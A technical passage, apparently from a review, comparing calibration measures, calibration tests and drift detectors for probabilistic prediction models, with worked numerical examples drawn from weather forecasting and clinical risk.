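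The same jump can accompany terrible decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster states a 50.01% chance of rain on days that turn out dry and 49.99% on days when it rains. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. The ECE is again about 0.5, so a user with a 50% threshold cannot tell from this value alone whether to expect perfect decisions or useless ones.

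### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues wanted a measure that changes little when the predictions change little. They define the distance from calibration as the average change needed to turn the model f into the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor g:

distance = min_g E| f(X) − g(X) |.

The rainy-day forecaster is only 0.0001 away from one who says 50% every day, and that forecaster is calibrated.

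Predictions and outcomes alone don't determine this distance. Suppose a model gives 45% to 1,000 patients and 55% to another 1,000, and half of each group has the event. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the nearest calibrated predictor gives everyone 50%, at a distance of 0.05. But suppose the records contain a marker that identifies 50 patients in the first group, all of whom have the event, and 50 in the second, none of whom do. Swapping the predictions of these 100 patients leaves 450 events among the 1,000 patients at 45% and 550 among the 1,000 at 55%. The swapped predictor is calibrated, and its distance from the original is 0.005.

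The smooth calibration error needs only predictions and outcomes. It is the largest value of

E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ]

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the prediction does. Without this last restriction, the weight could be +1 wherever the model's probability is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, and the result would be the ECE. In the example with 2,000 patients, the two predictions are 0.10 apart, so their weights can differ by at most 0.10. The smooth calibration error is 0.0025, against an ECE of 0.05.

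With D for the distance and S for the smooth calibration error, Rossellini and colleagues quote the relation

D²/8 ≤ S ≤ 2D.

A smooth calibration error of 0.01 therefore means the distance is between 0.005 and 0.28. Błasiok and colleagues prove that every measure based on predictions and outcomes alone leaves this kind of quadratic gap between the lower and upper limits on the distance. For analysts who use bins, they recommend adding the bin width to binned ECE, which gives an upper limit on the distance, apart from sampling noise. For the invented table of 200 patients in five bins, that limit is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26.

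The umbrella example shows that a small distance does not protect someone who acts at a sharp threshold. Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the predictions so that users cannot respond to a difference as small as the one between 49.99% and 50.01%. If the original distance is ε, both the ECE and the CDL of the noisy predictions are at most a constant times √ε. No method that adjusts each prediction separately can guarantee a better rate.

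### Measures that are both testable and actionable

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable, since no estimator works for every model. Distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. They propose a measure in between, the Cutoff Calibration Error:

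Cutoff = max over intervals I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |.

The analyst finds the range of predictions with the largest total surplus or shortfall of events, and divides that surplus or shortfall by the number of cases. In the invented table, the worst range of whole bins runs from 0.4 to 1 and has eight events too few, which gives 8/200 = 0.04. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.03 on this test by chance alone. That noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The analyst doesn't have to choose any bins to use this method.

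A user who trusts the model loses at most twice the Cutoff error, compared with the best rule that acts more readily as the predicted probability rises. Rossellini and colleagues also simulated 100 logistic regressions, many fitted to data with a curve the model could not reproduce. Models with a low ECE or Cutoff error led to decisions close to the best available. A low distance from calibration did not reliably indicate good decisions.

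Comparing only with rising rules limits the guarantee. Chatterjee and Barber describe a model whose stated probability is alternately 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high. With 50 alternating bands of equal size, the ECE is 0.2, but each band holds 2% of the cases, so the Cutoff error is only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. A user who knew the pattern could make far better decisions than one who trusted the model. Rossellini and colleagues reply that it is unrealistic to compare with other rules, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

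Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, seek to limit swap regret, the amount a user could have gained by replacing each action with another, for example by carrying an umbrella every time they had left it at home. The paper shows that no measure can both limit this regret for users who trust the exact probabilities and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows. Suppose a calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two cases in a sample share a prediction, so with hindsight a user could replace each prediction with the actual outcome and reduce the squared error by at least 1/9 per case. A measure that limits regret on every data set must therefore be at least 1/9 on this sample, however large it is.

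Their solution is to change how people use the predictions. Users first round each probability and then act on the rounded value. The matching measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Round each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that leave its average unchanged.
2. Estimate the worst-case decision loss of the rounded predictions, ignoring gaps small enough for the rounding itself to have caused.
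3. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, take the larger of the loss and 1/m each time, and report the smallest of these values.

In any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, a user who rounds predictions to the matching grid has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL, so an SCDL of 0.02 limits it to 0.08. The error in estimating SCDL from n cases shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, whereas the error for binned ECE, used with the same rounding idea, shrinks as 1/n^(1/3). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes slightly more than 100 times as many cases for SCDL and 1,000 times as many for binned ECE. With random rounding, two patients with the same prediction can receive different treatment. Always rounding down avoids this and gives the same protection, but the measure can then jump.

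Bairaktari and colleagues also suggest that the Cutoff error would miss systematic over- or underconfidence, which seems too strong. The model in the invented table is overconfident, and its Cutoff error is 0.04 rather than zero because the shortfalls all lie at the upper end of the scale. Their experiments support the narrower criticism that the Cutoff error stopped tracking regret when the best correction to the predictions was not a rising curve, while SCDL continued to track it.

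Chatterjee and Barber's neighbour method, which multiplies the residuals of cases with adjacent predictions, can also find alternating errors. For the model with 50 bands, the true squared error is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, the method's expected value is between 0.038 and 0.04, while the squared error measured with ten bins is at most 0.016 even without noise. Chatterjee and Barber prove, with no assumptions about the model, that an estimate from 10,000 cases is within 0.031 of its expected value with 95% probability. In practice, the gap is usually much smaller. A low value protects decisions only if the model's errors do not alternate faster than the sample can resolve. If they vary slowly, the square root of the expected value is close to an upper limit on the ECE, and therefore on the user's loss.

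| Measure | Error when estimated from n cases | What a low value guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Need not shrink | Small loss in every decision |
| Distance from calibration | Shrinks as n grows | A calibrated predictor is close by, but decisions can still be bad |
| Cutoff error | Shrinks as 1/√n | Small loss compared with rules that rise with the prediction |
| SCDL | Shrinks almost as 1/√n | Small loss in every decision, if users round first |
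| Neighbour method | Shrinks as 1/√n | Small loss, if errors vary slowly with the prediction |

### Truthfulness

Developers who compete on a calibration measure may be able to lower their score by misreporting, unless the measure is truthful, meaning that stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE is not truthful. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states them exactly never repeats a value, so ECE without bins compares each prediction with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and is at least 1/3 on the sample, while a forecaster who always states 0.5 scores close to zero. Binned and smooth measures have a milder form of the problem, because replacing all predictions with their average never raises the score and often lowers it.

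Their alternative uses only two bins. The analyst picks a random boundary, squares the total residual on each side, adds the two squares, divides by n², and averages the result over all boundaries. The expected score is the squared error of the predictions against the true probabilities, calculated with the same two bins, plus an amount that the forecaster cannot influence, so honest predictions give the lowest expected score. The difference is small, however. In the example, the honest forecaster's expected score is only about 4% lower than that of the forecaster who always states 0.5, so choosing between them still requires a proper score.

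### How often the problems arise in practice

Chidambaram et al. argue that the jumps in ECE may not matter for real models. For data with finitely many distinct inputs, they prove that ECE jumps only at models that give exactly the same probability to two or more inputs. A model with randomly perturbed outputs would almost never do that. They also tested a smoothed measure, which adds noise to the model's log-odds, on pre-trained image classifiers. It stayed close to binned ECE as they varied the number of bins from 1 to 100 and adjusted the amount of noise to match. On the two smaller image collections, the number of bins had little effect on each model's binned ECE or on which model appeared best calibrated.

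With a single bin, binned ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If 100 bins give nearly the same figure, the errors visible at that resolution must be mostly overconfidence or mostly underconfidence. For such a model, the Cutoff error is also close to the binned ECE, so it matters little which one is used. The evidence is limited because the experiments covered only the probability of the top class. Chidambaram et al. describe them as "by no means a comprehensive evaluation". Both measures average over neighbouring predictions, so neither would detect errors that alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence within the width of a bin.

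### Patients with the same prediction and different risks

Suppose 500 patients have a true risk of 10%, another 500 have a true risk of 50%, and a model predicts 30% for all of them. The event happens to 50 patients in the first group and 250 in the second, or 30% overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE, Cutoff error, distance from calibration and SCDL are all zero, yet its prediction differs from every patient's true risk by 20 percentage points.

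Doctors with a treatment threshold of 20% risk would treat all 1,000 patients, including 500 whose actual risk is half that. Doctors with a threshold of 40% would treat nobody, although half the patients have a risk above it. On the scale used above, the average loss is 0.05 in both cases. The guarantee for calibrated forecasts still holds, because it only compares rules based on the forecast alone. A doctor who can tell from a patient's record which group the patient belongs to can do better.

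The grouping loss measures this kind of error. Write Q for the true risk given all the recorded features and, as before, C for the true frequency given the model's output. The refinement part of the Brier score then splits in two:

E[C(1 − C)] = E[(Q − C)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term on the right is the grouping loss, the average squared difference between a patient's own risk and the average risk of patients with the same prediction. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model made full use of the features. In the example, the Brier score of 0.21 consists of a grouping loss of 0.04 and unavoidable uncertainty of 0.17.

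Predictions and outcomes alone can't separate these two terms. The same 300 events in 1,000 patients would occur if everyone's risk were 30%, and the grouping loss would then be zero. To detect grouping loss, the analyst has to split patients with similar predictions by a recorded feature and compare event rates. With enough cases, any split gives a lower limit on the loss. Splitting by sex might reveal none of it even if splitting by age would reveal all of it, so a low estimate shows only that the chosen features don't separate high risks from low ones. Small groups also differ by chance, which biases the estimate upwards in the same way as binned ECE.

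### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated overall and within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients receive a follow-up visit. The score might be too high for older patients and too low for patients at one clinic. Recalibrating each group separately fails because some older patients attend that clinic and would need both corrections.

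The usual measure assigns each patient a weight h(X), which is +1 inside a group and −1 outside it:

multicalibration error = max over groups of Σ_v | E[ h(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] |.

If the group is the low-risk half of the 1,000 patients with a prediction of 30%, the prediction is 0.2 too high inside the group and 0.2 too low outside it. The error is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, although the ECE is zero. Multicalibration also gives users a stronger guarantee if the collection of groups is rich enough. Gopalan and Hu explain that one multicalibrated model can then support decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a benchmark class, for many different loss functions at once.

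Multicalibration takes a lot of data. For a finite collection of groups, learning a model with multicalibration error ε takes about 1/ε³ cases in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 1,000 cases for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. Small groups need even more data because the measure weights errors by group size. If a model is calibrated overall but wrong by 0.05 for 1% of patients, the multicalibration error is only about 0.001. Ruling this out would take on the order of a billion cases.

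Checking a finished model against a short list of groups is easier. Estimating a frequency of about 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 outcomes. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, with predictions divided evenly into ten bands, the check needs about 3,200 members of the group, and so about 320,000 patients in all. For large collections of groups, the obstacle is computation. Okoroafor proves that for some collections, calculating the multicalibration error of an existing model is harder than training a new multicalibrated one. This matters to a regulator checking somebody else's model.

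These results are worst-case theorems, and Okoroafor reports no trials on real data, so they do not show how much patients or borrowers would gain. The benefit depends on how much a model's errors differ between groups, and correcting by age does little for a model that already uses age well. Corrections also add noise. Suppose a model gives 30% to the members of a group whose true risk is 35%. Replacing the prediction with the group's observed frequency removes a squared error of 0.0025, but adds a sampling variance of about 0.23 divided by the number of cases used to estimate that frequency. With fewer than about 90 cases, the correction makes the predictions worse on average.

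## How does a calibration measurement become a pass or a fail?

A calibration score alone is not enough to decide whether a model is acceptable. Because small samples are noisier, a binned ECE of 0.03 on 10,000 cases can be stronger evidence of miscalibration than 0.05 on 1,000. A hypothesis test at the usual 5% threshold can therefore reject the model with the lower score but not the one with the higher score. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) also describes this reversal.

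Someone who has to approve a model needs a rule with a definite verdict and a known rate of false rejections. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, sets out how to build one for models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or the position of a robot. It takes four choices:

1. The form of the forecast. A model may output a full probability distribution, a prediction interval or a cloud of simulated outcomes.
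2. The metric. The analyst can count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals, or look at where each outcome falls within its predicted distribution.
3. The hypothesis. "Acceptable" can mean exactly calibrated, not overconfident, or within a stated tolerance.
4. The test. The verdict can come once, from a fixed set of cases, or continuously while the model is in use.

### One check in full

A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Suppose a model issues 200 of them for independent cases. If its true coverage is 90%, the number of hits H follows a binomial distribution,

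P(H = h) = C(200, h) · 0.9^h · 0.1^(200 − h),

where C(200, h) is the number of ways to choose which h intervals are hits. The mean is 180 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2. An overconfident model has intervals that are too narrow, and so too few hits. Adding up the probabilities from the bottom gives P(H ≤ 172) = 4.3% and P(H ≤ 173) = 6.7%. The highest cut-off that keeps false rejections below 5% is therefore 172, and the model passes with 173 hits or more.

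If the true coverage is only 85%, the model fails this check 68% of the time. Nearly a third of such models would pass.

### Several levels at once

A model can have accurate 90% intervals and poor 50% ones, so Valentin checks a range of levels from 5% to 95%. If a model must pass ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-rejection rate, a perfectly calibrated model would fail 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, which leaves 0.5% for each. For the 200 intervals at 90%, this lowers the cut-off from 172 hits to 167, and the chance of detecting a true coverage of 85% from 68% to 30%.

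The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be here because neighbouring checks nearly always agree, since an outcome inside the 50% interval is also inside the 60% interval. The correction has to hold for any relation between the checks, so it makes no allowance for this agreement.

### The probability integral transform

A single test can replace the separate checks if the model outputs a full distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the position of the outcome within the predicted distribution,

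U = F(Y),

where F(y) is the predicted probability of a value no higher than y. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is a normal distribution with a mean of 17 °C and a standard deviation of 3.2 °C, and the temperature reaches 20.2 °C. The PIT is 0.84, because the forecast gave an 84% chance to a temperature no higher than that.

If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overconfident forecasts produce a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a biased mean produces a slope.

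The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap D between the share of PIT values at or below u and u itself. At the 5% level it rejects calibration if

D > √(ln 40 / (2N)),

which is 0.096 for 200 forecasts and 0.071 for 365. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends tests of this kind because they need no bins.

Valentin connects the PIT with coverage by folding the PIT value U around 0.5 to get V = |2U − 1|. In the temperature example V is 0.68, so the 68% interval is the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. The share of V values at or below 0.9 is exactly the coverage of the 90% intervals, and one KS test on V checks coverage at every level.

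A forecast can have evenly spread PIT values without being good. Issuing the long-run distribution of temperatures every day produces them, and *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) notes that many different forecasts can be calibrated in this sense. Errors can also cancel in the overall result. If 90% intervals cover 84% of outcomes on days when the model's stated uncertainty is small and 96% on an equal number of other days, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the intervals are too narrow when the model is most confident. Valentin's remedy is to group the forecasts by stated uncertainty and test each group separately.

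In *Calibration tests beyond classification*, Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) give an example of how much a coverage plot can miss. They fitted a straight line with normal errors to 100 points and checked it on 50 new ones. The predicted quantiles looked nearly calibrated, but the model failed their own test, which compares the real pairs of forecast and outcome with pairs in which the outcome is drawn at random from the forecast.

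### Rejecting only overconfidence

A robot that underestimates its uncertainty near a cliff may drive over the edge, but overestimating it only keeps the robot further away than necessary. Valentin therefore makes the test one-sided, rejecting a model only if coverage falls too far below the stated level. For the folded KS test, the permitted shortfall is √(ln 20 / (2N)), which is 6.4 percentage points for N = 365 forecasts.

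This test misses only small biases in the mean, though Valentin calls it effectively blind to bias in the mean. If a forecast has the right spread but its mean is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, its 90% intervals cover 89% of outcomes. If the mean is off by a full standard deviation, they cover 74%, and the test will detect the bias.

If a model fails, Valentin suggests widening all its predicted distributions until it passes. Passing on the same data would prove little, because those data determined the widening. The model therefore needs to be tested again on new cases.

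An analyst can also use a one-sided test to look for groups of people whose risk a model understates. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) trains several models on part of the data to predict where the original model's errors will be. It then tests whether, among the remaining cases with the highest predicted error, events exceed the stated risks by more than a tolerance. The analyst doesn't have to name the groups in advance.

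### Allowing a tolerance

With enough data, a test of exact calibration rejects models that are good enough for practical use. Suppose a model's 90% intervals have a true coverage of 89.7%, a shortfall few users would care about. In 100,000 cases, the expected number of hits is 89,700. Under exact calibration it would be 90,000, with a standard deviation of about 95, so the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level is about 89,844. The model fails this test about 93% of the time.

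Valentin proposes testing against the lowest coverage that the users would accept. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the null hypothesis becomes a coverage of at least 89%, the cut-off drops to about 88,837 hits, and the model passes. In the folded KS test, the tolerance adds to the permitted shortfall at every level. Valentin gives typical tolerances of one to five points. The tolerance is an engineering judgment about how much error is acceptable for the intended use, and people have to set it before they see the results because otherwise they could choose one that the model meets.

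*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives a test for yes-or-no predictions that uses two limits on a form of the distance from calibration. The test accepts models below the lower limit and rejects those above the upper one, with a bounded chance of error. The upper limit must be more than four times the lower, and the test offers no guarantee for models between the two.

### The weather experiment

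Valentin applied several of these tests to the same year of forecasts. A simple regression on the previous 30 days predicted each day's maximum temperature at one weather station in 2016. The 365 forecasts were normal distributions with an average standard deviation of 3.2 °C.

| Test at the 5% level | No tolerance | Tolerance of two points |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on PIT values, two-sided | Fail | Fail |
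| Coverage at 18 levels with Bonferroni correction | Fail | Pass |
| KS test on folded PIT values, one-sided | Pass | Pass |

The two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.001. Valentin attributes this to a small bias in the predicted mean, which would matter to a forecaster but not to an engineer who only needs wide enough intervals. This explanation is incomplete because the average forecast matched the average temperature to within a tenth of a degree, and a constant bias of that size would move the PIT values by only about 0.01. Skewed errors, or a bias that changes from day to day and averages out over the year, would fit the result better.

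The other two tests give different results because they are sensitive at different levels. The folded KS test allows a shortfall of 6.4 points at every level, although coverage varies much less by chance at the 95% level than at 50%. 95% intervals with an observed coverage of 88.6% therefore pass this test, whereas the separate check fails the model at about 91%. The observed shortfalls were at high levels, where the KS test is weak. Valentin prefers the KS test for its greater power, but it has more power only in the middle of the range, so a direct check is better for someone who relies on the 95% intervals.

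Both methods also assume independent forecasts, which consecutive days satisfy only roughly.

### Putting the burden of proof on the model

Passing one of these tests does not prove that a model is calibrated. Each test assumes that the model is acceptable unless the data contradict that assumption, so a poorly calibrated model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. With 20 forecasts and a two-point tolerance, the folded KS test would accept 90% intervals that contained only 13 of the 20 outcomes.

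In *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, LeDuc (2026) uses simulations to show how often a small test misses a known fault. The forecasts came from a filter that tracks a mass on a spring but ignores part of the spring's force. LeDuc counted how many outcomes fell between successive intervals and computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well calibration and miscalibration explain the counts. When the ignored force had medium strength, the method found strong evidence of miscalibration in 98% of trials with 2,000 cases, 64% with 200 and 9% with 20. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence for calibration, but with few cases it depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

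In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the model is unacceptable, and the model passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. As *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) explains, this reversal moves the burden of proof, and more data then make it easier for a good model to pass. The tolerance rule's null hypothesis is still that the model is acceptable, although Valentin describes the rule as a one-sided equivalence test.

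Suppose users of the 200 intervals at 90% need evidence that the true coverage is above 85%. If the true coverage were exactly 85%, the chance of 179 hits or more would be 4.1%, and the chance of 178 or more would be 6.5%. The model therefore needs at least 179 hits to pass.

| Hits out of 200 | Test of 90% coverage | Equivalence test against 85% | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer | Fail | Fail | Coverage is below 90% |
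| 173 to 178 | Pass | Fail | Neither conclusion |
| 179 or more | Pass | Pass | Coverage is above 85% |

A model with exactly 90% coverage gets at least 179 hits only 65% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 380 intervals, or about 8,100 if the users require a margin of one point instead of five. In large samples, the two tests can disagree in the other direction. For example, a model with 89,700 hits in 100,000 fails the test of exact calibration but easily passes an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

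Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, applied equivalence testing to human experts who had given 90% intervals for quantities with known values. Their test required coverage to be between 85% and 95%. With 80 intervals or fewer, no result could give a definite pass, and borderline results had to be decided by a random draw. In one of their data sets, 21 experts answered 16 questions each. The best expert had 14 hits, close to the ideal, and still did not pass. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that this expert is not well calibrated, which mistakes a failure to show good calibration for evidence of poor calibration. Sixteen questions were too few to support either conclusion. Even 16 hits would not have shown coverage above 85%, because an expert with exactly that coverage gets a perfect score 7% of the time.

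For event probabilities, an equivalence test needs an upper limit on the calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues cite theorems showing that this limit is hard to obtain for ECE without further assumptions. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022), Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues assume that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. They compute binomial confidence limits for every run of neighbouring predictions and combine them into a band that contains the whole calibration curve with 95% confidence. A model passes if the band lies within the tolerance.

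They tested this on three models that predict low birth weight, using a million US births not used to fit them. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a traditional binned test of exact calibration, rejected all three models with p-values near zero. The band distinguished between them. For one model, it included perfect calibration at every prediction and showed that a stated risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%. That is within a tolerance of two percentage points but not one. The method needs at least 5,000 cases to give a usefully narrow band.

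*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the bands to other quantities, such as the number of insurance claims. Its reversed test is too lenient for approving a model. The null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the tolerance for practically every case, so a band that fits within the tolerance over any part of the range rejects it, and a model can pass while being badly wrong elsewhere. An approval rule should require the band to fit within the tolerance wherever users will act on the predictions.

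### Rare events

If n independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it to plan a study of a painkiller: if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rule counts only failures that somebody would have noticed, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

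Suppose a model gives every case a risk of 1 in 1,000. After 300 cases without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk is still about 1 in 100, ten times the predicted risk. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an event, and if the model is exactly right, a run that long happens only about 5% of the time.

A workable test has to allow some events. Suppose a model states a risk of 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 cases, 12 or fewer events would show that the risk is below 2 in 1,000, and a model that is exactly right would pass about 79% of the time. Measuring the risk to within 10% of its value would take about 384 events, or about 384,000 cases. An ordinary test of exact calibration needs fewer cases but offers little protection against an understated risk. With 1,000 cases, the model would fail at four or more events, and if the true risk were twice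 the stated one, it would fail only 14% of the time.

Adding higher-risk cases to a test set does not help detect errors in the predictions for low-risk cases. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 cases with a predicted risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 cases with a predicted risk of 1 in 10. The model predicts 110 events in all, with a standard deviation of 10. If the true risk in the low-risk group is double the prediction, the expected total rises by only ten events, which is within its normal variation. The analyst has to test the low-risk cases separately, and only those cases count towards the sample size for that test.

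## How do the standard detectors find drift once outcomes are known?

A calibration test evaluates a fixed set of cases, while a drift detector checks for change after each new outcome from a deployed model. Most monitoring software offers three detectors: the Page-Hinkley test, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) and adaptive windowing (ADWIN). They usually monitor a stream of values x_t, where x_t is 1 if the model classified case t wrongly and 0 if it was right. A model that outputs probabilities normally predicts the event when it gives the event a probability above 0.5.

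### Page-Hinkley: adding up excess errors

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up the amount by which errors exceed their usual rate:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

Here μ is the usual error rate and k is an allowance for changes too small to matter. The alarm goes off when the sum g_t exceeds a threshold h. Suppose μ is 0.20, k is 0.05 and h is 20. While the error rate stays at 20%, the sum loses 0.05 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 30%, the sum gains 0.05 per case on average and crosses the threshold after about 400 cases. If the rate rises to 25% or less, the sum has no upward trend.

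*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the Page-Hinkley version, which replaces μ with the running average of all errors so far. Users then don't need to know the usual rate, but the average also includes errors made after a change. If the rise to 30% comes after only 1,000 cases, the expected sum peaks at about 19 after another 1,000 and then falls, so whether the alarm goes off depends on chance. If the rise comes after 10,000 cases, the average moves more slowly and the alarm goes off after about 420 more. A slow drift can go undetected because the average rises too.

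### DDM: comparing the error rate with its lowest point

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed DDM in 2004. After i cases, p_i is the share that the model got wrong, with standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and applies two rules:

- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min. DDM starts to save the incoming cases.
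- Drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min. DDM trains a new model on the cases saved since the warning.

DDM takes longer to detect drift when the model has worked well for longer. Suppose the error rate is 20% after 1,000 cases, which puts the drift threshold at 0.238. If the model then starts to get 30% of cases wrong, p_i + s_i crosses the threshold after about 360 more cases. If the change comes after 10,000 cases instead, the threshold is lower, at 0.212, but detection takes about 880 cases because the new errors are averaged with a longer record.

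DDM is also prone to false alarms, because it checks after every case and compares the current error rate, p_i, with the lowest rate so far. If p_i ever dips more than three standard deviations below the true error rate, the drift threshold falls below the true rate too, and DDM is certain to raise a false alarm once p_i returns to the true rate.

The original experiments measured the error of the final model, not the accuracy of the alarms. On one artificial data set with sudden changes, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. It made little difference to the error of a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on most of the data sets. In a test on electricity prices in New South Wales, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected misclassified 19.9% of the last week's cases, compared with 23.5% for a tree trained on all earlier data. Nobody knew whether or when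 the electricity market had drifted, so this test could not show whether the alarms were correct.

### ADWIN: comparing two parts of a window

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values and changes the window's length as the data change:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, in every possible way, and compare the two averages each time.
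3. If the averages for any split differ by more than ε_cut, raise an alarm, drop the oldest values and repeat step 2.

The basic bound is

ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but not over unlimited monitoring. With two halves of 500 cases and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and ln(4n/δ) is 14.5, so ε_cut = √(14.5/500) = 0.17. The error rates in the two halves must differ by about 17 percentage points for the detector to signal drift. With 5,000 cases in each half, they must differ by 5.8 points.

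The survey by Gama and colleagues gives an m twice as large, which would give 12 points for halves of 500, but the smaller m is correct. The bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality. With m as defined here, the chance that two averages with the same true mean differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²).

The basic bound holds for any values between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance. Software such as scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, from an open-source Python library, also tracks the variance σ² of the values in the window and uses

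ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′).

The software stores old values in blocks and tries splits only at block boundaries, so it sets δ′ to δ/ln n, which is less strict than the basic bound's δ/n. If the model gets 10% of the 1,000 cases wrong, σ² is 0.09 and the threshold falls from 17 percentage points to about 10. The limit on false alarms is then only approximate.

### Why a steady error rate can hide a loss of calibration

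The hospital's model B predicts a 5% risk of death for 800 patients and a 30% risk for 200 patients. Both risks are below 50%, so as a classifier the model predicts that everyone will survive, and its error rate equals the death rate. The table shows three possible changes.

| Change | True risk in the two groups | Error rate | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% and 30% | 10% | 0.080 | 0 |
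| A new drug halves deaths in the 30% group | 5% and 15% | 7% | 0.068 | 0.03 |
| Risk rises in one group and falls in the other | 7.5% and 20% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.04 |
| Half of all patients now belong to the 30% group | 5% and 30% | 17.5% | 0.129 | 0 |

The new drug makes the model overstate the risk for every patient in the 30% group, but the error rate falls, so a detector that checks for rising errors raises no alarm. In the third row the error rate doesn't change. In the last row it rises sharply, although every prediction is still right. Monitoring the Brier score instead would not fix this, because it also improves in the second row and gets much worse in the last. A detector has to monitor the calibration error itself to separate these cases.

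### Applying ADWIN to the calibration error

Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built a detector of this kind. It relies on what Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, calls a dynamic calibration curve, which maps each predicted probability to the frequency currently expected at that probability. For each new outcome, the system goes through four steps:

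1. Adjust the curve slightly towards the outcome.
2. Record the gap between the model's prediction and the curve as the calibration error for that case.
3. Pass this error to an adaptive window like ADWIN's, which raises an alarm if recent errors are larger than older ones.
4. After an alarm, offer the cases still in the window as data for updating the model.

The first step uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes the curve's coefficients in proportion to its latest error. Suppose the curve is logit(c) = a + b·logit(p), where p is the prediction, c is the expected frequency, and a and b are the calibration intercept and slope, which start at 0 and 1. If a patient with a predicted risk of 30% dies, the curve was too low by 0.70. With a step size of 0.01, a rises to 0.007 and b falls to 0.994, so the expected frequency at a prediction of 30% becomes 30.25%. One death barely moves the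 curve, but a long run of unexpected deaths moves it well away from the model's predictions.

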